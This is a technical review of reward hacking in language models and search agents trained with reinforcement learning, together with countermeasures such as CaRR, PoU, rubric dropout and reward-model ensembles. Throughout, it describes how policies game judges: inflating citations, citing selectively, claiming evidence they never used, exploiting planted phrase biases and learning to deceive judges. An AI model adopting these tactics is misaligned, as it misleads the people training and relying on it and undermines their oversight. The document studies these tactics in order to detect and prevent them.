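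In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. An accepted trick earns a larger advantage when most of the honest attempts in its GRPO group fail. The model produced almost none of the tricks naturally, so the researchers had to teach it the tricks first. The experiment therefore helps predict which known trick a model will exploit first, but not which new ones it will invent.

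#### Dating the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the logs of a finished run and estimates when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what changed, measures how common the change is at different steps, and then searches more closely around the point where it spreads.

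The better version of the agent raised an alert in all six hacked runs. Four of its estimated start dates fell within the plausible range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. Its estimates differed from the most frequent date by a total of 120 steps, 82 of which came from the format bias, which spread gradually. The total for a general coding agent built on the same language model was 198 steps. Simple monitors that checked a fixed set of steps missed three of the six runs. The specialised agent cost about five cents per run.

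The agent was better at identifying when the hacking began than at identifying what kind of hacking it was. It labeled the lexical bias on health questions "length inflation", though it had noticed the stock phrase "feel free" that earned the bonus. A developer who acted on the label might have added a length penalty and left the bonus in place. Wang and colleagues report no results for the two runs without hacking, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. They also planted only one bias at a time, whereas a natural judge may have several.

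### What carries over to preference-trained reward models

Both projects used prompted models as judges, rather than models trained on preferences. The exact exploitation rates are specific to these judges and rubrics, but the general pattern, in which the reward rises while quality stalls or falls, should carry over. Gao and colleagues had already found it with reward models trained on preference pairs, and there is more recent evidence from trained judges.

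Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then trained policies against those judges. Every policy trained with a judge that scored without reasoning first eventually earned high training rewards while its score from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a distance penalty nor added rubrics prevented it. A judge trained on pairwise choices agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 90% of test pairs, but the policy trained with it still hacked the reward. The labels came from a model, but noisier human labels seem unlikely to make a judge harder to exploit.

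With judges that reasoned first, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B also rose. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of the most successful policies, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of answering the questions. Its outputs also scored well on a public benchmark with a different judge. Although a falling score from a stronger judge is good evidence of hacking, a rising score is therefore weaker evidence of quality. This makes Scale AI's results with the weak judge easier to trust than the improvement with the strong one.

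The three kinds of judge error should carry over to Lv and colleagues' rubric generator, because a prompted judge still grades reports against the generated criteria. A reward model that produces a single number has no criteria to partly satisfy, so its errors are more likely to come from features that happened to be common in preferred reports, such as extra links. The exploitation rate would also need a new definition. One option is to measure how often careful readers disagree when the reward model scores a report higher than one from the previous checkpoint.

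Preference labels should help with incomplete rubrics, because a labeller reads the whole report and can reject it for padding that no criterion mentions. The labels capture only faults that labellers notice, so they may not help with links that don't support the claims. Turning preferences back into a rubric may also lose some of the benefit. In Lv and colleagues' published network-failure rubric, the penalty for misleading errors was a small part of the total weight, much as in the medical rubrics.

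CHERRL's findings about planted biases probably carry over best, since the policy responds to the reward whether a bonus comes from a prompt or from training data. A preference-trained model's biases may even be easier for the policy to find, because they tend to reward features that went with good reports, and CHERRL's policies usually exploited that kind of bias early. However, CHERRL's bonus was unusually large, at half the full range of the clean score. In a test with the lexical bias on health questions, cutting the bonus to 0.3 delayed hacking from step 91 to step 133, and smaller natural biases may take even longer to exploit.

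None of these experiments let the policy search. The judges could often recognise a false medical claim or a wrong sum from what they already knew, but without seeing the page, even the strongest panel couldn't tell whether a transit agency's accounts contain a particular figure. If the panel accepted claims it couldn't check, the exploitation rate would understate the problem for a search agent. A policy without search also can't choose convenient sources or stop looking too early. But a search agent can look up facts that these policies had to recall or invent, so some of the false claims that came with longer answers might be less common.

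## Exploits found in search agents

Unlike a language model that answers from memory, a search agent chooses which pages to retrieve and cite, so it partly controls the evidence that a labeller or reward model sees. Researchers have caught trained agents exploiting this control, but most documented cases involve outcome rewards or prompted judges rather than reward models trained on preferences.

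### How search widens the room for reward hacking

Suppose the bus agent reads the accounts of three transit agencies. Two saved money with electric buses and the third lost money. If the agent cites only the first two, every link supports its claim, and a judge reading all the cited pages will find nothing wrong. The judge would have to see the account the agent left out to notice the omission.

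Nakano and colleagues recognised this problem in 2021. Labellers judged WebGPT's claims by the references it had collected, which rewarded it for picking references that labellers would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. An agent that could fill in web forms might create its own evidence, for example by editing Wikipedia. They considered that risk very low for WebGPT because it could only send searches and follow links.

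Citations can also appear to support a claim when they don't. Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, and a reward model can make the same mistake. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, not on whether the cited works existed. It favoured the output of post-trained models, such as those tuned on instructions or preferences, 86% of the time, although post-training had raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that the preference model was rewarding quantity. The models in this study were not search agents, and Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven cause of the invented citations.

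Checking the whole search would take labellers too long. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) let each training run in *Chaining the Evidence* grow to 64,000 tokens, very roughly 48,000 words. Reading that would take a person more than three hours, many times longer than labellers usually spend on a pair of reports.

Finally, an agent can answer from memory and attach a source afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by giving a model five passages and asking for one citation per sentence. They then copied four words of the model's answer onto the end of a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though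 the article was still available.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 13% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on a dataset of web text. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, including Search-R1, that other groups had trained from the same model with rewards for right answers. None was detectably better, and one was 3 points worse on the web text. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so these rewards seem neither to have caused nor fixed the problem. However, the agents could not run their own searches in this test. A moved citation is also not always dishonest, because the altered passage contains some of the answer's words.

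### Tool calls that the agent does not use

*PoU* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for an agent that makes correct-looking tool calls and earns reward without really using the results. The agent may rely on one tool for almost everything, or reason as if it had found evidence when it had not.

They looked for both patterns in DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the live web with rewards only for correct formatting and right answers. It has a search tool that returns titles and snippets, and a browser that reads pages. The researchers trained a second version, DeepResearcher+, with an additional tool for searching a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. They then counted each agent's tool calls on 1,000 questions, along with those of an agent trained with their own method, Proof-of-Use (PoU):

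| Agent | Web search | Browser | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | 11.6% | – |
| DeepResearcher+ | 94.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| PoU | 51.8% | 20.7% | 27.5% |

DeepResearcher+ almost stopped opening pages when it had a third tool. Ma and colleagues think once the agent has earned some reward with a tool early in training, it keeps using that tool and hardly tries the others. The percentages alone don't prove the agent ignored its evidence, because snippets are often enough to answer a short factual question.

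In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the tool's results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next thing to check. The PoU agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers say this contrast held across questions and steps, but they give no rate, so the test shows that tool-call hacking happens but not how common it is.

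#### Paying the agent to use its evidence

After each tool result, a PoU agent has to state whether the result was helpful and list the passages it used. Its reward is the average of three parts.

The citation part gives each step +1 if this statement is well formed and the listed passages exist, and −1 otherwise. The score is the average over the run.

The evidence-use part tests one randomly chosen step. If the agent called the result helpful, the researchers replace the cited passages with unrelated text. With $q$ for the probability that the agent says "helpful" before the change and $q'$ for the probability afterwards, the reward is

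$$q - q'$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.7. An agent that calls everything helpful receives no reward. If the agent originally called the result unhelpful, the researchers instead insert a relevant-looking passage written by a language model and reward a rise in the probability.

The answer part is the average of the answer's F1 score and a judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether the answer follows from the cited passages.

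This design makes it harder for an agent to ignore evidence, but an agent could still learn to recognise relevant passages and then answer from memory, because the evidence-use part tests its verdict on a passage and not the reasoning that follows. The inserted passages also don't have to be true, so the agent is rewarded for calling plausible text helpful, which is a risky habit on the open web. Correctness makes up only a sixth of the total, so a wrong answer that follows from its citations can earn 0.73, while a right answer given immediately from memory earns 0.17.

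The PoU agent still answered more questions correctly. Its F1 averaged 56.9 over seven datasets, compared with 53.9 for DeepResearcher, although it was slightly behind on two. More than a third of the gain came from 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions draw on Wikidata, one of the sources for PoU's knowledge graph. PoU had also started by imitating runs written by GPT-5. DeepResearcher+ is a fairer comparison because it had the knowledge graph too. On two biomedical datasets, PoU scored 45.6 and 48.7, while DeepResearcher+ scored 37.1 and 42.4.

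Training collapsed in its later stages when the researchers removed the judge's rating of whether the answer followed from the citations. Testing two steps per run instead of one gave better final scores but required more computation. All of these scores measure whether answers are correct, so they don't show how much more often the agent used its evidence.

### Checking every fact behind an answer

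Zhang and colleagues studied a different shortcut, in which the agent skips most of the question. One of their training questions begins with a charity that supports three health organisations. One of these is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse" and that later moved into a former religious college in a city known for its stone buildings. The clues then lead through a bus station and a highway to a scenic road, and the question asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s.

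An agent trained with outcome rewards considered Ottawa and St Paul as the city in one question, didn't settle on either, and worked out the answer from the last few clues. The city was Kingston, Ontario, but the agent's answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, was right and earned the full reward. On a harder question about a journalist whom a spy had helped with a novel, the agent never identified the spy and guessed that the journalist, an Australian, was American.

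Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), rewards agents for doing the work they had skipped. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and organisations that the question doesn't name. A judge then checks the agent's final response in three stages.

1. The response has to name every hidden entity in a fact. This stops the agent from skipping clues, as it did with Kingston.
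2. The cited pages have to support the fact with those names filled in. This stops the agent from inventing names or facts. The system collects at most 20 cited pages, because an agent could otherwise cite everything it had retrieved and rely on the judge to find support somewhere.
3. The fact has to connect to the final answer through other supported facts. This stops the agent from collecting true but unrelated facts. Montreal also has a hospital called Hôtel-Dieu, which fits the clue about the name. But no page would show it moving into a college in Kingston, so the fact would earn nothing.

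The page limit is only a partial safeguard. The judge reads the text of all cited pages together, so a claim with the wrong link can still pass if another cited page supports it. In a later test, the agents cited about four pages per answer, well below the limit, so they could still have added more. The researchers do not report a training run without the limit, so it's unclear how much the limit matters in practice.

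The rubric score is the share of facts that pass all three checks. With $R_o = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = R_o\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{R}_r)$$

where $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric score divided by the highest in the GRPO group. If a question has ten facts and the group's best run gets eight of them through the checks, a right answer with four earns 0.85 and a right answer with none earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns nothing however good its citations are.

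#### Gains over outcome reward

The researchers trained agents with 4 and 30 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of difficult search questions. They gave the agents either 64,000 tokens per question, as in training, or 128,000. These are the average accuracies:

| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
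| Outcome reward only | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Outcome reward and CaRR | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

Agents trained with outcome reward alone improved at the length used in training, but with more room to search, they did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. They had learned to stop early, making fewer tool calls as training went on, while the CaRR agents made more. Some of CaRR's advantage may therefore come from longer searches, and the ablations don't include a reward for search length alone.

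The ablations used the 4B agent with 128,000 tokens:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full CaRR, rubric weight 0.3 | 36.6% |
| Rubric weight 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Rubric weight 0.1 | 30.8% |
| No check that hidden entities are named | 34.3% |
| No check that facts connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 27.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 28.7% |

Without the connection check, agents learned to exploit the rubric by finding entities that fitted isolated facts but had nothing to do with the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't count how often this happened.

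Rewarding citations in wrong answers gave worse results than using no rubric reward. When few runs in a group were right, wrong answers with good citations could score above the group's average, and training reinforced them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in a search agent with a hand-built reward for good search behaviour. The agent could raise its reward by getting worse. Its developer fixed this by rewarding the behaviour only when the answer was right. PoU also rewarded citations in wrong answers but still improved accuracy, so doing this isn't always harmful.

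The CaRR agents still took some shortcuts. On questions that all the 30B agents solved, with about ten facts each, an average of 4.5 facts per question passed all three checks before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training with outcome reward and 5.2 after training with CaRR. Even the best agent therefore left about half the facts without a full chain of evidence. A manual review found the judge right on 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 facts. But these entities and facts came from an agent that had not yet trained against the judge, so the judge could be less accurate on the trained agents.

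CaRR also improved the agents' reports. The 30B agent's score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 37.5 to 42.0, compared with 39.3 for outcome reward alone. This 4.5-point gain is about the same as DR Tulu's, even though the CaRR agent had not trained on reports. CaRR could not train an agent on the bus question because it has no chain of hidden entities and no known answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that follows the evidence

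*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) measured whether each part of a search run follows from the part before it. Think–search faithfulness means that a query matches the need the agent has just described. Information–think faithfulness means that the agent's next thought properly uses what it retrieved. Think–answer faithfulness means that the last thought supports the final answer. A language model judged the thoughts about retrieved information, and the researchers mainly checked whether the final answer's wording appeared in the last thought.

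Search-R1's queries usually followed from its thoughts, but on HotpotQA only 56% of its thoughts made proper use of the retrieved information. The figure was 24% for a version with an extra reward for correct formatting, although that version answered slightly more questions correctly. It often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing them.

These measures cover only what the agent writes. An agent might use a page without mentioning it, or summarise a page carefully and then answer from memory. Tests that change the evidence, like the "content" test, better show whether the answer depends on it.

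The researchers then added faithfulness to Search-R1's reward. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label about 24,000 examples for information–think faithfulness and trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on the labels. On 100 further examples, the reward model agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time. The agent earned 1 for a right answer and up to 0.05 for faithful thoughts. The faithfulness reward began only after the first pass through the training data and increased gradually.

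| Reward | Right answers | Information–think faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.608 |
| Faithfulness added from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 |
| Faithfulness added later | 44.7% | 0.697 |

Rewarding faithfulness at this small weight therefore did not reduce accuracy. Three runs with different random seeds scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the small gain is unlikely to come from one lucky run. Larger weights reduced accuracy. An additional reward for think–answer faithfulness made almost no difference, even to measured think–answer faithfulness.

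Xu and colleagues describe the run that used faithfulness rewards from the start as reward hacking. But its accuracy was no lower than with outcome reward alone, so the table shows a missed improvement more than harm. The faithfulness scores are also weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because they come from the reward model the agent trained on. They could also have risen if the agent had learned to write thoughts that merely sounded well grounded.

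### How much is known about preference-trained reward models

DeepResearcher's imaginary findings and the skipped clues in the Kingston question are exploits of outcome rewards, which gave full reward for a right answer however the agent reached it. In the CaRR ablation, the agent exploited a prompted judge with unrelated entities. Amazon's reward model was trained, but it learned from a language model's judgments of single steps, not from preferences between outputs.

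Direct evidence that search agents exploit preference-trained reward models is thin, and much of it comes from WebGPT. People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the imitation-trained agent 58% of the time after reinforcement learning and 68% of the time with best-of-64. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest overoptimisation as one explanation, but best-of-64 also benefits from more attempts at each question. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured in the WebGPT environment relied on a reward model in place of people, and RAG-Gym's drop on MedQA could be due to chance.

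The evidence is stronger outside search. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against preference reward models. The reward kept rising, but scores on external benchmarks eventually fell, and most responses came to contain patterns that the reward models scored highly. Links or selectively chosen sources could plausibly spread through a search agent's responses in the same way.

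The Tencent and Fudan runs would be good ones to examine for this exploit, because neither the training judge nor the final benchmark checked the linked pages. A researcher could take reports from several points in training, count the links, and check a sample of claims against the pages they link to. If the reward and the number of links rose while the share of supported claims fell, that would be direct evidence that the agent exploited rubrics learned from human preferences.

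## Tests of countermeasures

A developer who expects reward hacking can correct the reward model or the rubric before training the agent, or change the reward during training. Researchers have already tried DR Tulu's revised rubrics and CaRR's citation checks on search agents. The main tests of other countermeasures used chatbots and models that answer from memory. Most of these tests also used another model to judge quality, so a countermeasure could look effective because the resulting answers matched that model's biases.

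### Having a reward model find its own mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to generate examples that it scores wrongly. Their method, REFORM, starts with a language model that writes the kind of response people preferred. At each step, this model proposes its five likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words), and REFORM picks the token $t$ that minimises

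$$r(t) - \alpha \log \pi(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward model's score for the text so far with the token $t$ added, and $\pi(t)$ is the language model's probability for $t$. The first term lowers the score and the second keeps the text readable. The paper prints a plus sign between them, which would favour unlikely words. The result should be a good response with a low score. To get bad responses with high scores, the researchers train another language model on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and pick tokens that raise the score.

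The researchers produce new good and bad responses for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. If a new bad response outscores the original good one, or a new good response scores below the original bad one, they add it to the data with the correct label. They then train a new reward model from scratch. In one example, a misspelt answer to a request for help with stealing personal data scored 6.0, while the response people had preferred scored 3.4.

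The added pairs made the two training sets, both about chatbot safety, roughly 10% larger. To test the new reward models, the researchers padded responses with extra words, or capitalised, repeated or misspelt the harmful words in them. On average, these changes reduced the new models' accuracy less than that of ordinary reward models, although capitalisation was an exception. On unchanged test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could easily be chance. Training the old reward model further on the new pairs alone gave a much lower accuracy of 51.5%.

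Policies trained with the new reward models were as harmless as before or slightly more so, but only Gemini judged them. REFORM also assumes the original labels are correct, so it can correct a reward model that misapplies them but not one that has learned the labellers' mistakes. For example, if labellers never opened the links, a model trained on the reports they preferred would write reports with bad links too, and REFORM would treat those reports as good.

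In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used the same method to train reward models and the search models that retrieve and rank passages. They penalized a model whenever it scored an altered text above the original. The alterations included typos, swapped tokens and unrelated sentences. For the search models, they also pasted the query into irrelevant passages, which can move a passage up the rankings. Training on several kinds of alteration could protect a model better than training on one kind, even against the attack that the single kind was meant for. The reward models trained this way also reduced reward hacking in chatbots. A search agent depends on both kinds of model, but the researchers tested them separately, without an agent that could learn to exploit them together.

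### Averaging several reward models

An older idea is to train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that their mistakes differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the averaged error for $J$ models whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

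In the earlier best-of-16 example, averaging four independent scores raised the expected quality from 1.25 to 1.58. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores raises it only to 1.39, and adding more reward models cannot raise it above 1.44.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested averages of five reward models at Google. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that differed only in their final training on preferences, and to 90% with an average of five that had also been pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same labels, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation by a prompted model not trained on those labels also favoured averaging, but revealed more reward hacking than the larger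 reward model did.

Some exploits worked on all five reward models. About 8% of the responses in a chatbot dataset were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an averaged reward, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A search agent rewarded for factual support could similarly learn to leave figures such as winter range out of its reports to avoid getting them wrong.

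Agreement among reward models doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Suppose five reward models all add half a point for a link to a manufacturer's brochure. They would give the same scores if such links really made reports half a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that scores alone can't reveal an error common to every judge. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that a policy trained on a large ensemble with a shared bias approaches the policy that scores best on the biased average.

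Maths problems allow a firmer test because their answers are known. Afrin and Shihab had a small model attempt school maths problems up to 32 times each and used reward models to pick an answer. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over using one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better. In another test, four reward models were only about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the test judged quality with a further reward model, whose random errors can't be distinguished from an error that the four share.

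### Attacking the rubric before the agent does

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric by generating answers that exploit it. The system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the question. An attacker model then writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with the answer. In one example, the rubric only requires naming the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia.

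A verifier checks that the answer meets every criterion. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect exists and does serious harm. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

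The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, some of them labelled by objective correctness:

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written from the question | 70.1% |
| Revised after the attacker described possible defects | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers that met the rubric, without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| Strongest competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

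Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped much less than making it write a bad answer that passes the rubric. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small chatbots on 2,000 questions. The RubricArmor versions did best on 13 of 15 measures, all judged by GPT-4.1. The weakest chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the original rubrics and 24.3% with the repaired ones. For the strongest, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. The higher scores are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not track the training reward against a separate measure of quality.

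For research reports, the quality judge would be the weak point. An attacker could invent a figure for winter range and cite the brochure as its source. A judge that can't open the brochure might not confirm the defect, and the rubric would then stay unchanged.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. It scores all the answers to a question on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge still marks the whole rubric, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

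Dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers have the higher total on average, but it makes some advantages less dependable. Suppose bus reports A and B both beat report C, A on a single criterion with a weight of 5 and B on five criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, A loses its whole lead half the time, while B does so only about 3% of the time. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less consistent reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as a reason to use the method, not as an established explanation of its results.

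They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to separate test questions. The researchers tracked the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted (the overclaim rate), and the training reward on the full rubric. These are the 8B model's averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent or percentage points:

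| Measurement | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim rate | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Training reward, full rubric | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

All three measures of hacking improved, and training reward barely fell. The science result is more convincing than the medical one because both dropout rates also raised the stronger judge's score for the two smaller models. In the medical tests, 50% dropout raised the 4B model's score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a repeat of that run scored 23.1.

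Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Stopping the dropout run at its peak would have given 69.8. To stop at the peak, a developer would need a way to recognise it, such as the warning signal from the policy's probabilities.

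Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria all reward a clear structure, independent 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout, a variant, groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and model size. However, the largest gain, in the 4B medical runs, came from a comparison with the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. Both Block Dropout runs scored lower than the stronger one.

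Rubrics for search agents may have fewer criteria to drop. The medical and science rubrics had close to 30 criteria on average, compared with about 13 in the rubrics from Lv and colleagues' generator. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it could drop only one of the four in the bus rubric. If that one were factual support, the broad answer would get full marks for that step. A developer could exempt support from dropout, which the researchers suggest but did not test. Dropout cannot be applied to a reward model that gives only a single number, because there are no criteria to drop.

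### Collecting fresh labels during training

None of these measures uses human judgments of the reports the agent is currently writing. A developer could pause training, have labellers compare pairs of new reports, retrain the reward model on the old and new labels, and continue. If the agent had begun to write reports with sixty links, labellers could prefer reports with ten, and the reward model would no longer have to extrapolate from older reports with few links.

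Eisenstein and colleagues' results show why old labels may not be enough. For each task and model size, their 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet on two of the tasks, two models that had been pretrained separately picked different best outputs from a set of 16 more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs also diverged further, because the original labels did not determine how to score the new outputs.

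The main drawback is reading time. If each round needed 1,000 pairs of reports, with three votes per pair at 10 to 15 minutes each, labelling would take 500 to 750 hours. Meanwhile, the agent would have to wait for the labels or keep training on the old reward model. Labelling only the pairs on which several reward models disagree may not reduce the number of labels needed. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples this way did no better than choosing at random. It would also miss any mistake that all the reward models share.

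An experiment at NVIDIA gives some idea of the possible benefit, although it used automatic labels. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They paired these responses with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary ones as better, added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the attacks no longer worked.

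Chatbots trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Training was more stable than with averaged reward models. The best quality in a simulated setting rose only slightly. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using more than about 1,000 pairs of attack data lowered the final results, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

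People checked a sample of the attacks on three existing reward models and agreed that the high-scoring response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, so the automatic labels were mostly right. But a model's judgement can differ widely from people's. One reward model gave high scores to long responses with gibberish in the middle. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on it, while the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues still relied on models to judge the trained chatbots.

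The attacks also came from a policy built to find faults, so they may differ from what an agent learns in ordinary training. DR Tulu did revise its rubrics in response to its agent's latest answers, but a language model wrote them. Human labels could correct faults that such a model misses, provided the labellers have time to open the links. Checking even ten links per report at a minute each would add 20 minutes to every comparison, or 1,000 hours to a round of 1,000 pairs with three votes each.

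## Trials in live search and shopping products

A company that runs a search product can test a newly trained model with an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the old one over the same period. If the difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance, the new model caused it. Three Chinese companies reported such tests in 2026 for systems trained with rubrics or preference labels.

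### A soft gate at RedNote

RedNote is a social platform where many people search other users' posts for advice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchLLM, the model that writes RedNote's AI answers. A separate system fetches posts and web pages, and SearchLLM plans the answer, picks evidence from these results and writes the response. It is not a full search agent because it doesn't choose its own queries.

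Language-model judges and simple rules score each answer on many dimensions. To calibrate the judges, the developers collected expert labels on 40,000 samples, including past failures. Experts label answers in two groups. The blind group sees only the query and the answer, so the judge's reasoning can't influence it. The assisted group also sees that reasoning and the cited evidence, which helps it spot plausible but invented details. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups. On the bus question, the blind group might accept the broad answer's figure for winter range, while the assisted group could see that the brochure doesn't mention it. On held-out answers, the judge that checks for invented claims matched expert labels 91.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model that wrote its own rubrics.

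Nine of the scores cover basic requirements, such as factual grounding, consistency and format. With $s_i$ for these scores and $U$ for a weighted average of the others, such as usefulness and conciseness, the reward is

$$R = U \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\log\frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)$$

This gate has no threshold, so the model earns some reward for partial progress. Failing a basic requirement lowers the reward but doesn't eliminate it. An answer that scores 0 on one requirement and 1 on the other eight keeps 60% of $U$, and one that fails two keeps 36%. An answer with one complete failure and a $U$ of 1 would therefore score higher than an answer that fully meets all nine requirements but has a $U$ of 0.55.

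Replacing a weighted sum of the same scores with the gate raised the average score for avoiding invented claims from 0.971 to 0.984 and the score for handling evidence from 0.586 to 0.709. The judges that supplied the reward also produced these scores, but experts in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries preferred the gated model's answers too. The model trained on the weighted sum improved on all three groups of basic requirements, so the final results don't clearly support Wu and colleagues' argument that a weighted sum sacrifices these requirements to raise other scores.

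In the live trial, each version received 10% of traffic. The model trained with reinforcement learning had 1.03% higher valid consumption and 2.81% fewer repeat searches than the model before that training. Valid consumption is the share of sessions in which the user stays on the answer for more than five seconds. A repeat search is a reworded query straight after seeing the answer. People also audited a sample of answers every day for severe errors, which was the only live measure of whether answers were true. Wu and colleagues say the error rate stayed minimal but give no figure, and they don't say how long the trial lasted.

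### Labels from purchases at Taobao

In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took their labels from what shoppers did on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. They started from a purchase and traced the shopper's earlier actions backwards. A language model rewrote these actions as a conversation with a shopping agent. For example, comparing three products became a request to explain the differences. The model then wrote one response that fitted what the shopper did next and another with a deliberate fault, such as a false product detail. For the final recommendation, the pair was the product the shopper bought and a similar one they had considered. Annotators checked 500 of these steps and accepted 94.2%.

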